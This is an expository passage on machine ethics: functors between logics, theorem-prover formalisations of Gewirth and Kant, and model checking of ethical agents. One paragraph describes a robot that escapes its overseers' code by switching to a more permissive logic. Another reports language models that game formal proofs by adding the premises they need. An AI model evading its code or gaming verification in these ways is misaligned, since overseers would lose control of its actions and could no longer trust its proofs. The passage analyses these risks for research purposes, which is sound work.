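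Traditional logic is mostly concerned with whether B follows from A. A category also records how, because two proofs of B from A can be two different arrows. This is useful to overseers who want to know a robot's reasons as well as its conclusions. For example, a robot might have two proofs from the same facts that it may enter a patient's room, one using a rule about emergencies and the other a rule about cleaning, and its overseers may care which it used. If they care only whether a proof exists, they can merge all the proofs of B from A into one arrow, which gives a simpler kind of category called a preorder.

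### Moving a permission between hospitals

A functor is a map F from one category to another. It sends each object A to an object F(A), and each arrow f: A → B to an arrow F(f): F(A) → F(B). It must send identities to identities, and F(g ∘ f) must equal F(g) ∘ F(f). When the arrows are proofs, translating a whole proof therefore gives the same result as translating its parts and joining them.

Here is an invented example, which does not come from the 2011 chapter. A robot has worked at North Hospital and moves to South Hospital, where the code uses different terms. Each hospital has a few rules for giving a drug, and each rule is an arrow:

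| Hospital | Rule | In words |
|---|---|---|
| North | n1: Signed → Authorised | If a doctor has signed for the drug, it is authorised |
| North | n2: Authorised → MayGiveN | If the drug is authorised, the robot may give it |
| South | s1: Approved → Listed | If a member of staff has approved the drug, it is on the ward list |
| South | s2: Listed → Released | If the drug is on the ward list, the pharmacy has released it |
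| South | s3: Released → MayGiveS | If the pharmacy has released the drug, the robot may give it |

An engineer translates Signed as Approved, Authorised as Released, and MayGiveN as MayGiveS. Each of North's rules now needs a counterpart at South. For n1 this must be a proof of Released from Approved. South has no single rule for that, but s1 followed by s2 will do. For n2 it is s3. The proof of permission then moves across as follows:

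1. n2 ∘ n1: Signed → MayGiveN. This is North's proof that the robot may give the drug.
2. F(n2 ∘ n1) = F(n2) ∘ F(n1). F is a functor.
3. F(n1) = s2 ∘ s1 and F(n2) = s3. These are the engineer's choices.
4. F(n2 ∘ n1) = s3 ∘ (s2 ∘ s1): Approved → MayGiveS. This is a proof in South's code that the robot may give the drug.

The engineer had to check only two rules to translate every proof built by chaining them. A code with a hundred such rules would need a hundred checks, no matter how many proofs the robot had stored. A real code also contains "and", "if … then" and "ought", so the engineer would also have to check that the translation respects the logical rules for those. The robot still has to find out whether anyone at South has approved the drug for its patient.

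The attempt can also fail. Suppose South releases a drug only after a second nurse has signed for it, which means s2 is missing. Then no proof leads from Approved to Released, so n1 has no counterpart and this translation is not a functor. A robot that required a functor would find this gap before giving the drug, whereas one that matched words by similarity might assume that what counts as permission at North also counts at South.

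Taylor wrote software for translations of this kind. It includes several versions of propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". One mapping turns proofs from axioms into natural deduction, which could help robot ethics because Bringsjord's group wanted overseers to read proofs in that form. Another mapping uses the deduction theorem. If one can prove C from B when A is given, one can prove C from A ∧ B alone. Applied to a hospital, this mapping would take a proof that relies on the hospital's code without stating it and add the code to the premises. But Taylor's dissertation has no chapter on ethics, and it leaves natural deduction for the cognitive event calculus, a relative of DCEC, to future work.

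### What gets lost in translation

A functor guarantees that if B follows from A, then F(B) follows from F(A), but it does not guarantee the reverse. Logicians say that it preserves provability but need not reflect it. Suppose North's code also has the formula Requested, meaning that a nurse has asked for the drug, but no rule that leads from a request to permission. South does not distinguish doctors from nurses, so the engineer translates Requested as Approved too. F is still a functor, since North has no rule about requests whose translation could fail in South. South's rules imply that the robot may give a drug when someone has approved it. If the robot translates that proof back into North's terms, with Approved read as Requested, it will give drugs there whenever a nurse asks.

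People often merge terms like this when they connect databases. In one of Taylor's examples, one vocabulary has separate words for brothers and sisters, while the other has only "sibling".

The same gap matters for the doctrine of double effect, because clauses F1 and F3b of the DCEC version depend on what the prover *cannot* derive. A functor carries proofs from North to South, but it doesn't guarantee that what is unprovable at North is also unprovable at South. South may well forbid something that North's code doesn't address. A robot could therefore correctly conclude at North that an action satisfies double effect, translate everything by a valid functor, and reach a false conclusion at South.

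A translation can be a functor without preserving meaning. As an extreme case, suppose F sends every formula of North's code to ⊤ and every proof to the identity arrow on ⊤. F is a functor because it sends identities to identities, and composing the identity with itself gives the identity. But F translates both "the robot may end life support" and "the robot must not end life support" as ⊤, which is provable in South's code.

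In *Logic Explanation of AI Classifiers by Categorical Explaining Functors*, Fioravanti, Giannini and colleagues (2025) encounter a related problem when they try to explain neural networks by yes-or-no rules. The networks' inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the obvious method is to round them, counting 0.5 and above as yes. This can fail when a network has several stages. Suppose the first stage rates the danger of a situation at 0.2, and the second raises the alarm at any danger above zero. The network raises the alarm. But if each stage is explained separately, the rules imply that it does not raise the alarm, because the first stage's 0.2 rounds to zero.

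Fioravanti and colleagues therefore use only functions that pass a coherence test, which requires that rounding the inputs first never changes the rounded output. These functions form a category, and a functor turns them into yes-or-no rules, so the explanations of the stages always combine into a correct explanation of the whole. But every constant function passes the test, so a network that answered "permitted" to every question would count as coherent.

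### When does "permitted" keep its meaning?

An obvious remedy is to require that the functor preserve the logical operators. The translation of ¬A should be the negation of the translation of A, and likewise for "ought". Permission is then preserved too, because SDL defines it as ¬O¬. This requirement rules out the functor that sends every formula to ⊤, but only because that functor sends ¬A to ⊤ instead of ¬⊤. It preserves "and", "or" and "if … then", and it also preserves "ought", because SDL makes every logical truth obligatory.

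A translation that preserves every logical word can still fail to reflect provability, because South's code may contain additional rules. The engineer could ask for a *full* functor, one for which every South proof of F(B) from F(A) is the translation of some North proof of B from A. If F is full and preserves "not" and "ought", South can prove a translated permission only where North can prove the original. Category theorists also speak of "faithful" functors, but the name is misleading here. A faithful functor never merges two different proofs of B from A. Since a preorder has at most one arrow from A to B, even the functor that sends everything to ⊤ is faithful.

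This demand is strong because it requires the two codes to agree about everything that North's vocabulary can express, so it helps a robot only when the hospitals differ in wording. The codes J* and O* from the night shift in intensive care differ in substance. R1 ought to end its patient's life support under J* and continue it under O*. A functor from J* to O* that preserved "ought" and left the names of actions unchanged would make ending life support a duty under O* too. R1 would then have contradictory duties, which Horty's logic excludes, so no such functor exists. The robot can infer from its absence that the codes disagree, but not which of them is right.

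Suppose the translator may also rename actions. If we replace "ends life support" with "keeps life support on", and "delays the drug" with "gives the drug on time", the duties under J* become exactly the duties under O*. Every proof from the J* duties becomes a proof from the O* duties, and the opposite replacement turns it back. The two sets of duties therefore have the same structure, although J* requires the robots to let patients die or suffer and O* requires the robots to care for them.

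So "permitted" keeps its meaning only if the action words also keep theirs, and no test on proofs can establish that they do. Someone who knows what happens on the ward has to confirm that South's and North's formulas for giving the drug describe the same act. A rule that let a robot adopt any code with the same structure as its own would let it move from O* to J*.

The axioms behind a translation need the same care. In 1963 Saul Kripke explained "necessarily P" as "P is true in every world accessible from ours", and Taylor shows how to use this to translate modal logic into first-order logic, which ordinary provers can handle. With "acceptable" in place of "accessible", the same translation works for "it ought to be that P". But Kripke also assumed that every world is accessible from itself, which is right for necessity because whatever is necessary is true. For obligation, it would mean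 that our world is acceptable and that everyone in it does what they ought to do, which is the premise the hospital proof had to add by hand. An engineer who reused Kripke's axioms unchanged would build that premise into the robot without noticing.

Even a well-known translation between logics can change what a sentence claims. Intuitionists, who follow the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, do not accept that ¬¬A always implies A. In 1925 Andrei Kolmogorov showed how to turn any classical proof in propositional logic into one that they do accept. His method puts a double negation in front of every sentence letter and replaces each use of the disputed axiom with a proof that the translated sentence follows from its own double negation. A classical proof that a drug is safe becomes an intuitionist proof that it is not the case that the drug is not safe, which intuitionists consider a weaker claim.

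### Lokhorst's robot

Gert-Jan Lokhorst made a similar proposal in 2011 without category theory. Lokhorst pointed out that a robot's list of dos and don'ts may be inconsistent or incomplete, and that this can depend on the principles the robot reasons with. It might therefore be desirable for robots to reason, to some extent, about their own reasoning. Lokhorst called this field computational meta-ethics and suggested borrowing the tools of computational metaphysics, in which philosophers run theorem provers on metaphysical arguments.

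Suppose such a robot receives Chisholm's four sentences about the surgeon. It could use a prover to show that they lead to a contradiction in SDL. It could then use a model finder to find a situation in which all four are true in the two-place version, with its ranking of worlds. These results would show that the contradiction depends on the choice of logic. Comparing logics this way is a more modest ability than translating proofs from one logic to another, but it handles the case that a robot confined to SDL cannot, and the software for it already exists.

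The robot would still need a reason to blame the logic rather than the rules. SDL would also produce a contradiction if two overseers had written rules that really did contradict each other, and some more tolerant logic would again find the rules consistent. People can tell the cases apart because they know that surgeons sometimes stay away and that the remaining duties still make sense. A robot could apply that knowledge only if someone had written it down or the robot had learned it some other way.

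Licato and Bringsjord discuss a deeper difficulty, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised against Piaget. If children acquire richer ways of thinking by forming and testing hypotheses, they must already be able to represent those hypotheses. Propositional logic cannot express "for all", so a mind limited to it could never form the hypothesis that would teach it what "for all" means. Licato and Bringsjord answer that learners start with partial interpretations and improve them through contact with parents and the world. But they concede that the process that changes a mind's concepts must be at least as expressive as first-order logic, and that engineers cannot count on a system to produce a more expressive logic spontaneously from a weaker one.

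A robot that reasons over SDL therefore needs another logic to reason in, and people have to supply it. Licato and Bringsjord note that any device no more powerful than a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, does nothing beyond classical deduction in a first-order theory. Bringsjord has long argued that human minds can do more than that, and the RAIR Lab's publication list (2022) includes papers from 2004 and 2006 on "hypercomputing minds". If Bringsjord is right, people may reason outside every logical system, as Piaget's position suggests, but the robot will reason over some systems only from within another. If that other system has a flaw like SDL's, the robot will be no better off than before.

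One of the three demands of 2006 was that the code the overseers chose should bind the robot. A robot free to change its logic could escape the code by switching to a logic in which a forbidden action is permitted. The overseers keep control if they also choose the top-level logic and write its rules for switching, but they must then foresee when a switch is appropriate. In the refugee camp example, someone has to write the rule by which the robot determines that it is no longer in combat.

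### What came of the idea

Piaget turned to category theory late in life. Ireson-Paine (2013) traces this history in *Re: Categories in developmental psychology!*, a message to a mailing list of category theorists. Piaget's later work distinguished comparing things from transforming them, and used morphisms, another name for arrows, to describe comparison. In a 1986 study, Philip Davidson asked 36 boys and 36 girls aged five to seven to place coloured tiles on a game board while preserving a relation shown in a picture. This ability appeared before operational reasoning or together with it, which seems at odds with the idea that mappings between structures are a mark of the most advanced thinking. Placing tiles is much easier than translating a logic. Category theory can describe both, but that does not make either a sign of maturity.

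Few psychologists followed Piaget in using category theory. Ireson-Paine, who used to teach artificial intelligence to psychologists, met only one in the department at Oxford who had heard of it. Researchers still occasionally try to apply it. *A structural approach in cognitive developmental research with category theory* uses it to repair mathematical inconsistencies in Piaget's account of "groupings", the structures he attributed to children's thinking.

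The roboethics proposal has had even less of a following. The 2011 chapter is the only title in the RAIR Lab's list from 2011 to 2022 that mentions category theory, and the lab's later work on ethics uses DCEC and related systems. In 2021 the group returned to the problem of inconsistent information and proposed "adjudicator" agents, which weigh conflicting reports from other agents and then solve an ethical problem. That task calls for a logic of arguments rather than functors between logics. No deployed robot seems to make ethical decisions by translating between logical systems as the chapter proposed, and nobody outside the group appears to have tested the idea.

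## Can a whole ethical theory be put into a theorem prover?

Lokhorst's robot would compare logics by running provers on them, which is easier if one prover can handle them all. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) describes LogiKEy, a framework that lets human logicians compare logics this way. Its users choose a logic, formalise an ethical or legal theory in it, and test the theory on cases. If a result looks wrong, they can change the theory or the logic. They don't need a new prover for each logic, because LogiKEy defines every logic inside one stronger logic, classical higher-order logic (HOL).

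First-order logic applies "for all" only to individuals, such as patients, while higher-order logic (HOL) also applies it to properties, sets and functions. No program can settle every question in HOL, but Benzmüller and colleagues reply that easy problems stay easy after translation and that the provers performed well in their case studies. Most of this work uses Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that includes a model finder called Nitpick. A person writes the main steps of a proof, and automatic provers fill in the rest.

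### "Obligatory" as a function on sets of worlds

LogiKEy treats a sentence as the set of possible worlds where it is true. "Not" then turns a set into its complement, and "and" turns two sets into their overlap. "Obligatory" is one more function of this kind. In system E, a logic by Lennart Åqvist that ranks worlds much as Hansson did, it takes two sets, one for the duty and one for its condition. Write v ≥ x for "world v is at least as good as world x", and φ(v) for "φ is true in v". Then O(ψ | φ), "given φ, it ought to be that ψ", has this definition:

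∀v ((φ(v) ∧ ∀x (φ(x) → v ≥ x)) → ψ(v))

The part before the last arrow picks out the best φ-worlds, those at least as good as every φ-world. The whole formula means that ψ is true in all of them.

This is an ordinary HOL formula, so an ordinary prover can reason with it. For example, it can help with the earlier question of whether R2's duty to deliver a painkiller on time still applies when it rains. Let φ mean that R2 is on duty, ψ that the drug arrives on time, and ξ that it is raining. Assume ≥ is transitive, so if v ≥ u and u ≥ x, then v ≥ x.

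1. O(ψ | φ). Given: when R2 is on duty, the drug ought to arrive on time.
2. ¬O(¬ξ | φ). Given: there is no duty that it be dry when R2 is on duty.
3. It is raining in some best φ-world. Call that world u. From line 2, by the definition.
4. Let v be any best world where R2 is on duty and it is raining. Then v ≥ u, because u is also such a world.
5. u ≥ x for every φ-world x, because u is a best φ-world.
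6. v ≥ x for every φ-world x. From lines 4 and 5, by transitivity.
7. So v is a best φ-world, and ψ is true in v. From lines 6 and 1.
8. O(ψ | φ ∧ ξ). The same holds for any v chosen in line 4.

The duty therefore extends to rainy shifts as long as some of the best worlds are rainy. Isabelle proves the general principle with one command. Benzmüller and colleagues also used Nitpick to show that the principle can hold when the ranking is not transitive. Their printed query supports only a weaker claim, because it tests the principle for a single choice of φ, ψ and ξ. The original claim is still true, since the principle holds for every choice when three worlds beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors.

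The code for system E takes about thirty lines. A pen-and-paper proof shows that the embedding is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in E exactly when its translation is valid in HOL.

### Two logics and one privacy law

To compare E with SDL, Benzmüller and colleagues took a case from the European Union's data protection regulation. A company must process personal data lawfully and erase any it has processed unlawfully. Its contract with its customer requires it to keep data it has processed lawfully. It has processed Peter's data unlawfully. These statements have the structure of Chisholm's paradox, and in SDL a prover found a contradiction within milliseconds. The prover also derived a duty to kill Mary, whom the rules never mention. In E, Nitpick found a situation where all the statements are true, and another showing that they don't imply a duty to kill Mary.

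The printed tests for E don't cover whether the company should erase Peter's data, which is the question the company would ask. E has the same limitation here as Hansson's semantics had with the absent surgeon. E implies an unconditional duty to keep the data, because the company processes it lawfully in the best worlds. The duty to erase stays conditional until someone adds a rule for applying it to the facts.

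*Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) repeats the exercise on a newer law. It reports that SDL could represent parts of the article on prohibited systems, and that a conditional logic handled selected duties that arise after violations. A third logic, which covers agents and time, apparently has only infinite models. Existing tools search for finite models, so they could not check whether a formalisation in that logic was consistent.

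### Gewirth's argument in Isabelle

The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose contradicts themselves unless they accept that all such agents have a right to freedom and well-being. He called this the Principle of Generic Consistency. It appeals to some AI researchers because it seems to bind any rational agent, whatever the agent wants. In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) propose building safe AI on this principle, using theorem provers in a sandbox, on the grounds that a system's alignment with human values may fade but its rationality can only increase.

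Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, reconstructed the argument in Isabelle. They used Carmo and Jones's logic of ideal and actual obligations, and added a way to express that something is true from every agent's standpoint. Their main premises are:

| Premise | In words |
|---|---|
| Goodness 1 | If an agent acts for a purpose, the purpose is good for that agent |
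| Goodness 2 | If a purpose is good for an agent, so is whatever the agent needs to achieve it |
| Goodness 3 | If something is possible, then it ought to be the case, given that it is necessarily good for an agent |
| Freedom | Every agent needs freedom and well-being for any purpose, and can have them or lack them |
| Ought | If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible |
| Interference | Someone interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state cannot come about |

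An agent has a right to something if it ought to be that nobody interferes with the agent's having it. The proof then runs roughly as follows:

1. I act for some purpose. Supposed.
2. The purpose is good for me. By Goodness 1.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve it. By Freedom.
4. My freedom and well-being are good for me, and necessarily so. By Goodness 2, since the same reasoning works from every standpoint.
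5. It ought to be that I have them. By Goodness 3 and Freedom.
6. It ought to be possible for me to have them. By Ought.
7. It ought to be that nobody interferes with my having them. By Interference.
8. I have a right to them. By the definition of a right.
9. Every agent has this right, since "I" could be anyone.

Isabelle checks the whole proof in under a second on an ordinary laptop. Nitpick also found a model of the premises, so they do not contradict one another. But the model contains only one individual, so it does not show whether the premises stay consistent when two agents' freedoms conflict.

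Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add Goodness 3 and Interference, which they describe as implicit premises of the original argument. They also had to change "ought implies can" to "ought implies *ought to* can", which they consider closer to Gewirth's text. Goodness 3 is a major addition, although they call the problems they fixed minor. It takes the argument from what an agent values to what ought to be, which is the step a sceptic about Gewirth would attack. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller explain it as an "instrumental" obligation from the agent's own perspective, but the formula is stronger, because it covers every agent and holds from every standpoint. If freedom is necessarily good for you, it follows from *my* standpoint that you ought to have it. The formal version therefore includes among its premises the concern for others that Gewirth claimed to reach by logic alone.

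Interference has odd consequences too. If a disease makes a patient's well-being impossible, the premise implies that somebody is interfering with it.

This weakens the case for using the principle to restrain AI. A robot that accepts all the premises must accept the conclusion, but one that rejects Goodness 3 does not seem to contradict itself.

### Kant's universal law as an axiom

Kant held that you should act only on a maxim, or personal principle of action, that you could will everyone to follow. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) uses about a hundred lines of code to add this rule as an axiom to an existing Isabelle version of Carmo and Jones's logic. A maxim consists of a circumstance C, an act A and a goal G, as in "When I am short of cash, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, to get some easy money."

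Singh follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who reads Kant as prohibiting maxims that would defeat their own goals if everyone adopted them. If everyone short of cash made false promises, lenders would stop lending and the promises would bring in no money. The formal version has these parts:

- An agent wills a maxim if, in every world where C holds, the agent does A.
- A maxim is effective for an agent if G comes about exactly when the agent wills the maxim.
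- A maxim is not universalisable if it would not be effective when everyone willed it.
- If a well-formed maxim is not universalisable, it is prohibited.

The last rule covers only "well-formed" maxims, meaning those whose circumstance does not already contain the act or the goal. Singh added this condition after finding that the rule led to a contradiction for maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". Kant scholars had not discussed the condition, and Singh presents it as a philosophical discovery made with the help of the prover.

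Singh reports three verdicts. Lying is prohibited, because it works only if someone believes the lie, and nobody would believe a statement that everyone used as a lie. Joking is permissible, because a joke can amuse people who don't believe it. Lying to a murderer who comes to the door looking for a victim is also permissible. Korsgaard argues that such a murderer hides the plan to kill, so the maxim is really to lie to a liar.

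The printed proofs do not support these explanations. The proof about lying lists five assumptions but uses only three: that the maxim has its three parts, that it is well-formed, and that its circumstance holds. It doesn't use the assumption that the maxim is about lying, or the one about trust. The same steps would prove that a maxim of helping one's neighbours is prohibited, if that maxim counted as well-formed.

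The cause seems to be the definition of "well-formed", which requires "if C, then A" and "if C, then G" to be false in every world. A conditional is false here only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so in a well-formed maxim the circumstance C always holds and the act A and goal G never happen. The agent therefore never wills the maxim, so it is never true that everyone does. "If everyone willed it, it would not be effective" is then automatically true, and the axiom prohibits the maxim. The definition should require only that C sometimes holds without A, and sometimes without G.

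The joke proof makes the same three assumptions, so joking can be proved prohibited as well as permissible. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", the proof's assumptions contradict one another. The murderer proof uses two of its six assumptions, and neither is among the three that formalise Korsgaard's reasoning. Singh notes this and explains that those three are too weak to produce a prohibition.

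Singh also ran eight tests of faithfulness to Kant, such as whether obligations can contradict each other. The new version passed all eight, an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passed two, and the logic without Kant's rule passed none. Three of the tests require the system to prohibit something, but none requires it to permit a harmless act. A test of that kind would have exposed the problem.

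Singh acknowledges another problem that correcting the definition would not solve. A maxim of lying for quick cash if one is named John Doe passes Kant's test because few people have that name. Someone has to decide that a name is morally irrelevant before the maxim reaches the prover. For this and other reasons, Singh does not consider the system ready for use.

### Using people merely as means

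Kant also said that one must never treat people merely as means, but always at the same time as ends. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, formalise this rule with causal models instead of deontic logic. A model lists the possible actions, their consequences, the goals of each action, and whom each event affects for better or worse. An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals benefits them and none harms them. It treats them as a means if one of its goals would not have come about without something that affects them. An action is permitted if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

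| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Bob gives Alice flowers only because her delight will make Celia happy | Forbidden |
| Bob does the same, but also wants Alice to be happy | Permitted |
| Bob borrows $100 from Alice and intends never to repay it | Forbidden |
| Bob has a leg amputated to save his own life | Permitted |
| Bob lets Alice drown when he could rescue her | Permitted, until a further rule is added |
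| Bob wastes his artistic talent | No satisfactory answer |

In the drowning case, Bob doesn't use Alice for anything. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add the rule that, among permitted actions, one should choose an action whose goals benefit the most people. This rule requires Bob to rescue Alice. It does not help with the wasted talent case, since enjoying life and making art both benefit Bob.

Lindner and Bentzen's test for means avoids a fault in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test, which can classify a drug's side effect, such as a rash, as a means to the patient's recovery. Their test changes a single event and keeps the rest of the model the same. If the patient would still recover without the rash, the rash is not a means.

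Lindner and Bentzen also offer a stricter reading, under which an action treats everyone it directly affects as a means. The two readings give different results for switching a trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. The first permits the switch because that person's death does not help to save the others. The stricter reading forbids it because the switch affects that person and none of the action's goals benefits them. Lindner and Bentzen leave the choice of reading to whoever builds the model. They say they are trying only to show that their version of Kant's ideas is useful for machine ethics, not to get close to a correct interpretation of Kant.

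### Is it still the philosopher's theory?

The faithfulness proof for system E compares two mathematical objects, a logic and its translation. There is no such proof for Gewirth or Kant, because their books have no formal semantics to compare the code with. A prover can establish that a conclusion follows from a set of formulas, and a model finder can show that the formulas are consistent, but neither can show that the formulas are true or that Gewirth would have accepted them.

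Provers can still do useful work. Benzmüller and colleagues report that the prover Leo-II found a previously unnoticed inconsistency in Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God. Critics of Gewirth can now object to particular premises instead of arguing about the whole book.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller answer the worry about meaning by arguing that words such as "good" and "interfere" get their meaning from their role in a theory, and that we can judge a set of axioms by which theorems it yields and which it rules out. This is reasonable if the axioms weren't chosen to produce those theorems. But they added some of their premises because the argument needed them, so the fact that the conclusion now follows is no evidence that those premises capture what Gewirth meant. Consequences nobody was aiming for, such as the one about disease, are a better test.

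LogiKEy lets experts try out sharper definitions of legal and ethical terms and see what follows from each. Benzmüller and colleagues concede that many of these terms are vague, sometimes on purpose, and that LogiKEy does not remove the vagueness.

More recently, Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026) described faithfulness proofs that Isabelle itself can check, which reduces the risk of logical errors. Their paper, *Many Logics, One Methodology*, so far covers such proofs for propositional and first-order modal logic. They also warn about assumptions hidden in software libraries. For example, some mathematical libraries stipulate that 1/0 = 0 because this is convenient for provers, but people and AI systems that reuse the library may take it for a mathematical truth.

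Even a faithful embedding can prove statements that are true of the models but are not theorems of the original logic. *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026) points out that this can happen when a theory quantifies over propositions or properties, because a proof in HOL can use ones that the original logic cannot express. The paper supplies a detector for such proofs. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's version of Gewirth's argument also quantifies over purposes and properties, so it would be worth running the same check on it.

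### Language models that draft the formulas

Formalising a theory by hand takes expert time, and language models can now produce a first draft. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, tested this on 103 short arguments, 47 of them typical of bioethics. A model translated each argument into one of four logics, and Isabelle tried to prove the conclusion. If the proof failed, the model received the failed step and revised the explanation, up to three times. GPT-4o with SDL did best, ending with a valid proof in 77.67% of cases. Both models in the study are now old, so current ones may well do better.

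Farjami and colleagues counted a valid proof as success, and a model can produce one by adding the moral claim it needs. In one example, a patient confused by fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment, and the conclusion is that you ought to give it. With SDL, GPT-4o added that you ought to treat when the benefit is the main consideration and the reason against treating no longer counts. With Carmo and Jones's logic, it added that the duty to promote well-being takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous. The choice of logic therefore influenced which moral principle GPT-4o added. The study did not assess whether people would find the added premises natural.

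*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tests a safeguard in which the model first translates the premises and the conclusion, and only then looks for a proof from the fixed premises. This prevents it from changing a premise to make a proof work, but it may still mistranslate a premise in the first step.

Mistranslation is hard to detect automatically. *FaithformBench* (2026), which concerns mathematics, requires among other things that a valid step of reasoning become a true formal statement, but a program that translated every valid step as "0 = 0" would meet that requirement. The paper notes that its conditions are not sufficient. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) adds that there is still no precise, checkable definition of a faithful formal proof, even in mathematics, and that powerful automation can hide a gap that a step-by-step translation would reveal. This happened in Singh's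 proof about lying, which the automatic provers completed without the premises that were supposed to explain why lying is wrong.

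## How are acting and learning robots checked against ethical rules?

A prover can show what follows from an ethical code, but a hospital robot runs a program, which may depart from the code even when every derivation is valid. The hospital proof assumed that R1 and R2 meet their obligations. Engineers can replace part of that assumption with a check on the program itself, usually by model checking, in which a computer examines every state a system can reach to see whether a stated property holds.

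### A robot with six states

Suppose a robot may give a patient a drug only if a doctor has approved it, and the doctor can withdraw approval at any time. The robot's program checks for approval once, before the robot leaves the dock.

| State | Robot | Approved? | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the dock | No | 1, 2 |
| 2 | At the dock | Yes | 1, 3 |
| 3 | On the way | Yes | 4, 5 |
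| 4 | On the way | No | 6 |
| 5 | Giving the drug | Yes | 1 |
| 6 | Giving the drug | No | 1 |

The property to check is □(giving → approved), where □ means "always". The checker starts in state 1 and finds every state reachable from there: 2, then 3, then 4 and 5, then 6. State 6 breaks the property, so the checker reports the path 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 as a counterexample. The engineers see that the doctor changed her mind while the robot was in the corridor. They make the robot look up the approval again at the bedside, so that state 4 now leads back to state 1. Only states 1 to 5 are now reachable, and none breaks the property. The robot can run forever in infinitely many ways, but every run stays within those five states, so checking them covers every run.

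A robot that never left its dock would also pass this check, so the engineers should check that whenever the doctor approves the drug, the patient eventually gets it. The corrected robot fails this second check because the doctor could keep approving the drug and withdrawing approval forever. Since the doctor's behaviour causes this failure, the engineers would probably limit the property to approvals that last.

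The main practical obstacle is the number of states, which can double with each additional yes-or-no fact, so thirty such facts allow about a billion. The table might also differ from the program. Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs, removes this risk by running the actual program on a modified virtual machine that tries every possible execution.

### Choosing the least unethical plan

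Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, then at the University of Liverpool, helped extend Java PathFinder to agents that store beliefs, goals and plans. In 2013 they applied it to an agent that flies an unmanned aircraft. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, assumes that the agent's normal plans already comply with the Rules of the Air. The agent reasons about ethics when no normal plan applies or one has failed. It then asks a route planner for alternatives, each of which comes with a list of the ethical concerns it risks violating.

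Every concern has a numerical rank, with higher numbers for graver violations. The agent prefers the plan whose gravest violation has the lower rank. If the plans tie, it compares how many violations of that rank each plan has, and then does the same for lower ranks. A plan with several slight violations therefore always beats a plan with one grave violation. The agent ignores how likely a violation is and how much damage it would do.

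Dennis and colleagues worked out three emergencies with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot:

| Emergency | Options, with the ranks of the concerns they violate | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes fail on the runway | Left, over the runway lights: 1, 2. Right, towards a member of staff: 1, 3. Straight on, towards a manned aircraft: 4 | Left |
| An aircraft approaches head-on, and turning right has not helped | Left: 2. Emergency landing: 2, 3, 4. Return to base: 4 | Left, then return to base |
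| Fuel is low and there is no safe landing site | Field with power lines: 1, 2, 3, 4. Field with people: 2, 5. Empty public road: 2, 4 | Road |

This lets the agent choose an action even when every option breaks a rule, which is also the purpose of contrary-to-duty obligations. But a contrary-to-duty obligation applies only after a breach, whereas these concerns always apply. An aircraft that lands on the road has still violated two of them, and the agent has a record of this.

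The model checking covered the head-on encounter, in which the other aircraft could appear or disappear at any moment and each plan could succeed or fail. Dennis and colleagues verified four properties, one for each concern. For the gravest concern, the agent chooses a plan that risks hitting an aircraft only if every plan it has not yet tried also does. For each less serious concern, it chooses a plan that raises it only if every untried plan violates something at least as serious. Each check explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer of the time.

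Dennis and colleagues conclude that the agent always makes the most ethical choice, but the four properties do not quite establish this. If a faulty agent tried the emergency landing before returning to base, it would choose badly, because the landing violates concerns of ranks 2, 3 and 4, while returning violates only one concern, of rank 4. The agent would still pass all four checks, because returning to base also violates the gravest concern. They mention that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent picks the best option.

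More alarmingly, the printed program for the brake failure lists the ranks in reverse, with 4 for damaging the agent's own aircraft and 1 for hitting a manned one. Under the published rule, an agent with those ranks would drive straight into the manned aircraft. The agent reportedly turned left, so the mistake is probably only in the listing. Checking that the agent obeys its stored ranks would miss such a mistake, but checking the four properties would catch it because they list the concerns in the intended order.

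The later journal article *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) states the result more carefully, saying that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". In the 2013 prototype, those beliefs came from routes that the programmers had written in advance for each emergency. If a planner failed to detect the people in a field, the agent might land there, and the proof would still be correct.

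### A smart home that would not evacuate

Checking that an agent follows its rules does not show that the rules are right. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, therefore recommend also checking specific scenarios in which people agree on what the agent should do. In one version of the fuel emergency, they added an empty field to the landing sites and ran the check for every combination of available sites. The aircraft landed on the road only when the empty field was unavailable.

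Some people argue that such checks are unnecessary if everyone affected has approved the rules. Dennis and Fisher reply with an example from their own work, in which a smart home that follows the doctrine of double effect catches fire at night. The home can turn on the lights and tell people to leave, but they can leave only if they can see. The programmers gave the lights a utility of −1, because they use electricity, and people's safety a utility of 10.

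The home ruled out evacuation because the doctrine forbids harmful means. People needed the lights to see their way out, but the lights had negative utility, so they counted as a harm used as a means to safety. The home also intended the lights to be on, which broke the rule against intending anything bad.

The system's designers could not agree on a solution when they first published it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The cost is then a side effect, because people could see just as well if the electricity were free. A family could easily approve the original version, since each line looks sensible. The fault becomes clear only when someone asks whether the home evacuates people in every fire, day or night.

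### Simulating the consequences first

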